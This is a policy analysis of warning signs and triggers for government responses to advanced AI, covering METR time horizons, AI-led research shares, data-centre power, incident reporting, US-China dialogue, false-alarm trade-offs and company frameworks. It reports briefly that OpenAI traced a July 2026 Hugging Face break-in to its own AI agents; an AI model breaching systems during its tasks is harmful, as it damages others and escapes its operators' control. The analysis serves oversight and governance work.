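In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. With 12 months to prepare, officials therefore could not reliably tell whether AI had reached two of the three triggers. They could measure the 10-hour trigger, but AI had already passed it. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours, and METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

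Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the three trends reach 167 hours between January and June 2027. A 12-month response begun in October 2026 would finish about four to nine months late. The trend could slow, and a 50% success rate is too low for work that has to be reliable, though it may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

The 15-month column adds three months for testing a model, publishing the result and making a decision. All three triggers then fall below 16 hours, and AI has already passed them.

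A government that has already drafted the legal orders and trained the inspectors might need only three months to prepare. The trigger would then depend much less on the trend. With 12 months to prepare, the highest trigger is 2.5 times the lowest, but with three months it is only 1.3 times. However, testers would need tasks that take a skilled person up to about 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks.

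### How good are the other signposts?

Companies' reports on the share of their research done by AI come closer to what governments want to know. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its model Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. If that share keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each month, it will pass half, the level at which Sarma and colleagues would have planners reconsider, in about February 2027. If it follows an S-shaped curve, as the spread of new technologies often does, it could pass half in October 2026.

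Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and "leading" work under human supervision may not count as automating it. OpenAI uses a different measure. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", also by its own measurements. A government can't compare the two companies until they report the same measure.

Outsiders can estimate computing power without relying on companies' own claims. Epoch AI, a research group, ranks the largest AI data centres by power capacity, and put the largest in operation at about 946 megawatts in September 2026. Sites this big take time to build, which gives some warning. But power capacity does not show whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers, and a country could spread its training over smaller sites.

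Incidents are hard evidence of danger, but they can take months to become public. Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 break-in within days, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. But Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July covered breaches going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Reported incidents may also rise only because companies have become more open. If each report brings a penalty, companies have a reason to look less carefully for incidents.

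Diplomatic contact is easy to observe but hard to interpret. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). In its statement the next day, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Trump said the same day that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News.

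Another meeting would therefore be weak evidence of either country's plans, since talking requires almost no concessions and either side could use it to gain time. An agreed definition of a reportable incident or a visit by technical inspectors would be better evidence. A missed meeting in November would also be ambiguous, because the two governments could postpone it over trade or Taiwan.

### False alarms and deception

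In the repeated two-country game, the losses from false alarms depend on how the countries respond. With the harm from haste at 3, lasting mutual restraint is worth 15 to each country and lasting mutual racing 10.2. Suppose each round has a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm that somebody has raced. If an alarm ends restraint for good, restraint is worth 12.7, so each country loses nearly half of the gain from choosing restraint over racing. If both countries instead race for one round after an alarm and then return to restraint, restraint is worth 14.6.

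The milder response can still deter cheating. A country gains 0.12 on average by racing alone for one round and loses about 0.4 when there is an alarm. If the false-alarm rate is 10 per cent, the signpost must detect at least 40 per cent of real breaches. This is a fairly low standard, although the calculation assumes that both countries see the same alarm and keep to the one-round limit.

Combining signposts can reduce either false alarms or missed breaches, but increases the other. Suppose two signposts each catch 80 per cent of breaches and each give a false alarm 10 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. A government that acts only when both indicate a breach gets false alarms 1 per cent of the time but catches only 64 per cent of breaches. If it acts when either does, it catches 96 per cent but gets false alarms 19 per cent of the time. Requiring both makes sense before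 a drastic step such as sabotage, while one should be enough to request an inspection. These figures don't hold if both signposts rely on the same company's statements, because their errors are then not independent.

A rival can also hide the evidence by training at undeclared sites or by keeping its best AI system for internal use, where public tests would miss it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, keeping systems internal makes pacing harder to sustain. False alarms can also come from domestic sources, since an American company seeking government support has a reason to exaggerate a Chinese programme.

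A trigger can deter a rival only if the rival knows about it, but if a government publishes the exact trigger, the rival learns how far it can go without a response. A government could publish the indicator and the response, and keep the timing of its checks secret.

### Triggers that companies have already written

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, High and the more serious Critical. OpenAI first treated a model as High on 5 February 2026. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical, and paused internal work on the model wherever that work did not meet stronger controls. It confirmed the Critical level on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. Two days later it began releasing Astra to selected customers, but limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

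The threshold therefore changed what OpenAI did, but OpenAI had written the threshold, decided when Astra had crossed it and chosen the response. The two levels were reached only seven months apart, so a safeguard that took 12 months to build would have been five months late even if work had begun when the High level was reached. The Hugging Face break-in also came before OpenAI had declared any model Critical.

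Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped the pledge in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

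A company that pauses while it is level or behind may hand the lead to a less careful rival. But if every company paused only when it had a significant lead over all the others, at most one would pause and the rest would carry on. If the top companies were close together, none would pause, however great the danger. Each company would also have to know how far ahead it is, even though its rivals hide their newest models.

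A promise to pause if the main rivals verifiably pause too would address the same worry about falling behind, and it would let every company stop. Without trusted inspectors, though, each company could wait for another to go first.

### What makes a trigger credible

Someone other than the company or government that has to act should be able to read the indicator. The evaluators whom Amodei wants inside AI companies could do this for research automation and unreleased models, if they could publish a warning without the company's permission. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that the US government build its own capacity to test models and set up a central office to coordinate its response to AI risks. If an indicator is used between countries, both sides would have to accept the reading.

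The response also has to be ready and affordable. A government whose only options are doing nothing and starting a crash programme will probably ignore a doubtful signal. It could use two triggers instead. If the horizon doubles every four months, the government could begin 12 months of preparation at 21 hours and make the final, costly commitment at 99 hours, when three months remain. A false alarm at 21 hours would waste some preparation but would not start a race.

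A trigger should be hard for whoever sets it to abandon. Anthropic could drop its pledge because the pledge was self-imposed. Legislators could put a company's trigger into law, so that weakening it would take a public vote. No court can hold the United States and China to a trigger, so each would keep to it only while it expected to lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. That favours small responses that either side can reverse.

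The two governments could begin with their channel for reporting AI incidents. Each probably knows of some incidents that the other has not announced. If Beijing reported one that American intelligence had already detected, Washington would have some evidence that Beijing was using the channel honestly, and Beijing could check Washington in the same way. Neither could safely hide its incidents, because it would not know which ones the other had already detected.
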